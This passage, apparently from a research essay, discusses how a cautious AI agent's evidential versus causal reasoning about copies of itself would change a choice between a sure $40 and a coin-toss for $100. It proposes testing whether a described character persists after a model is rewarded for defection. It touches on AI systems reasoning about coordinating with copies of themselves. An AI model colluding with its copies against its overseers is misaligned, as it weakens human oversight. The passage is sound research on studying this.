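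Dhoot and colleagues think that a small move towards causal reasoning suits a cautious agent. Such an agent might prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100. If it treats its choice as evidence about what a thousand copies will do, and the copies' coin tosses are independent, gambling will almost certainly earn more in total than the sure payments. Evidential reasoning could therefore make the agent bolder. With their utility function, however, the agent would still prefer the sure payments, because one toss is worth about $38 to it and a thousand independent tosses about $38,000, less than the guaranteed $40,000.

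A description that explicitly told a model how to treat copies of itself might have a larger effect, but this experiment didn't test one. Developers have a reason to try, since Anthropic already evaluates its models' decision-theoretic reasoning to understand how future systems may choose to interact with their copies. One test would be to reward Kimi for defection, give it a character described this way, and then reward defection again to see whether the character survived.
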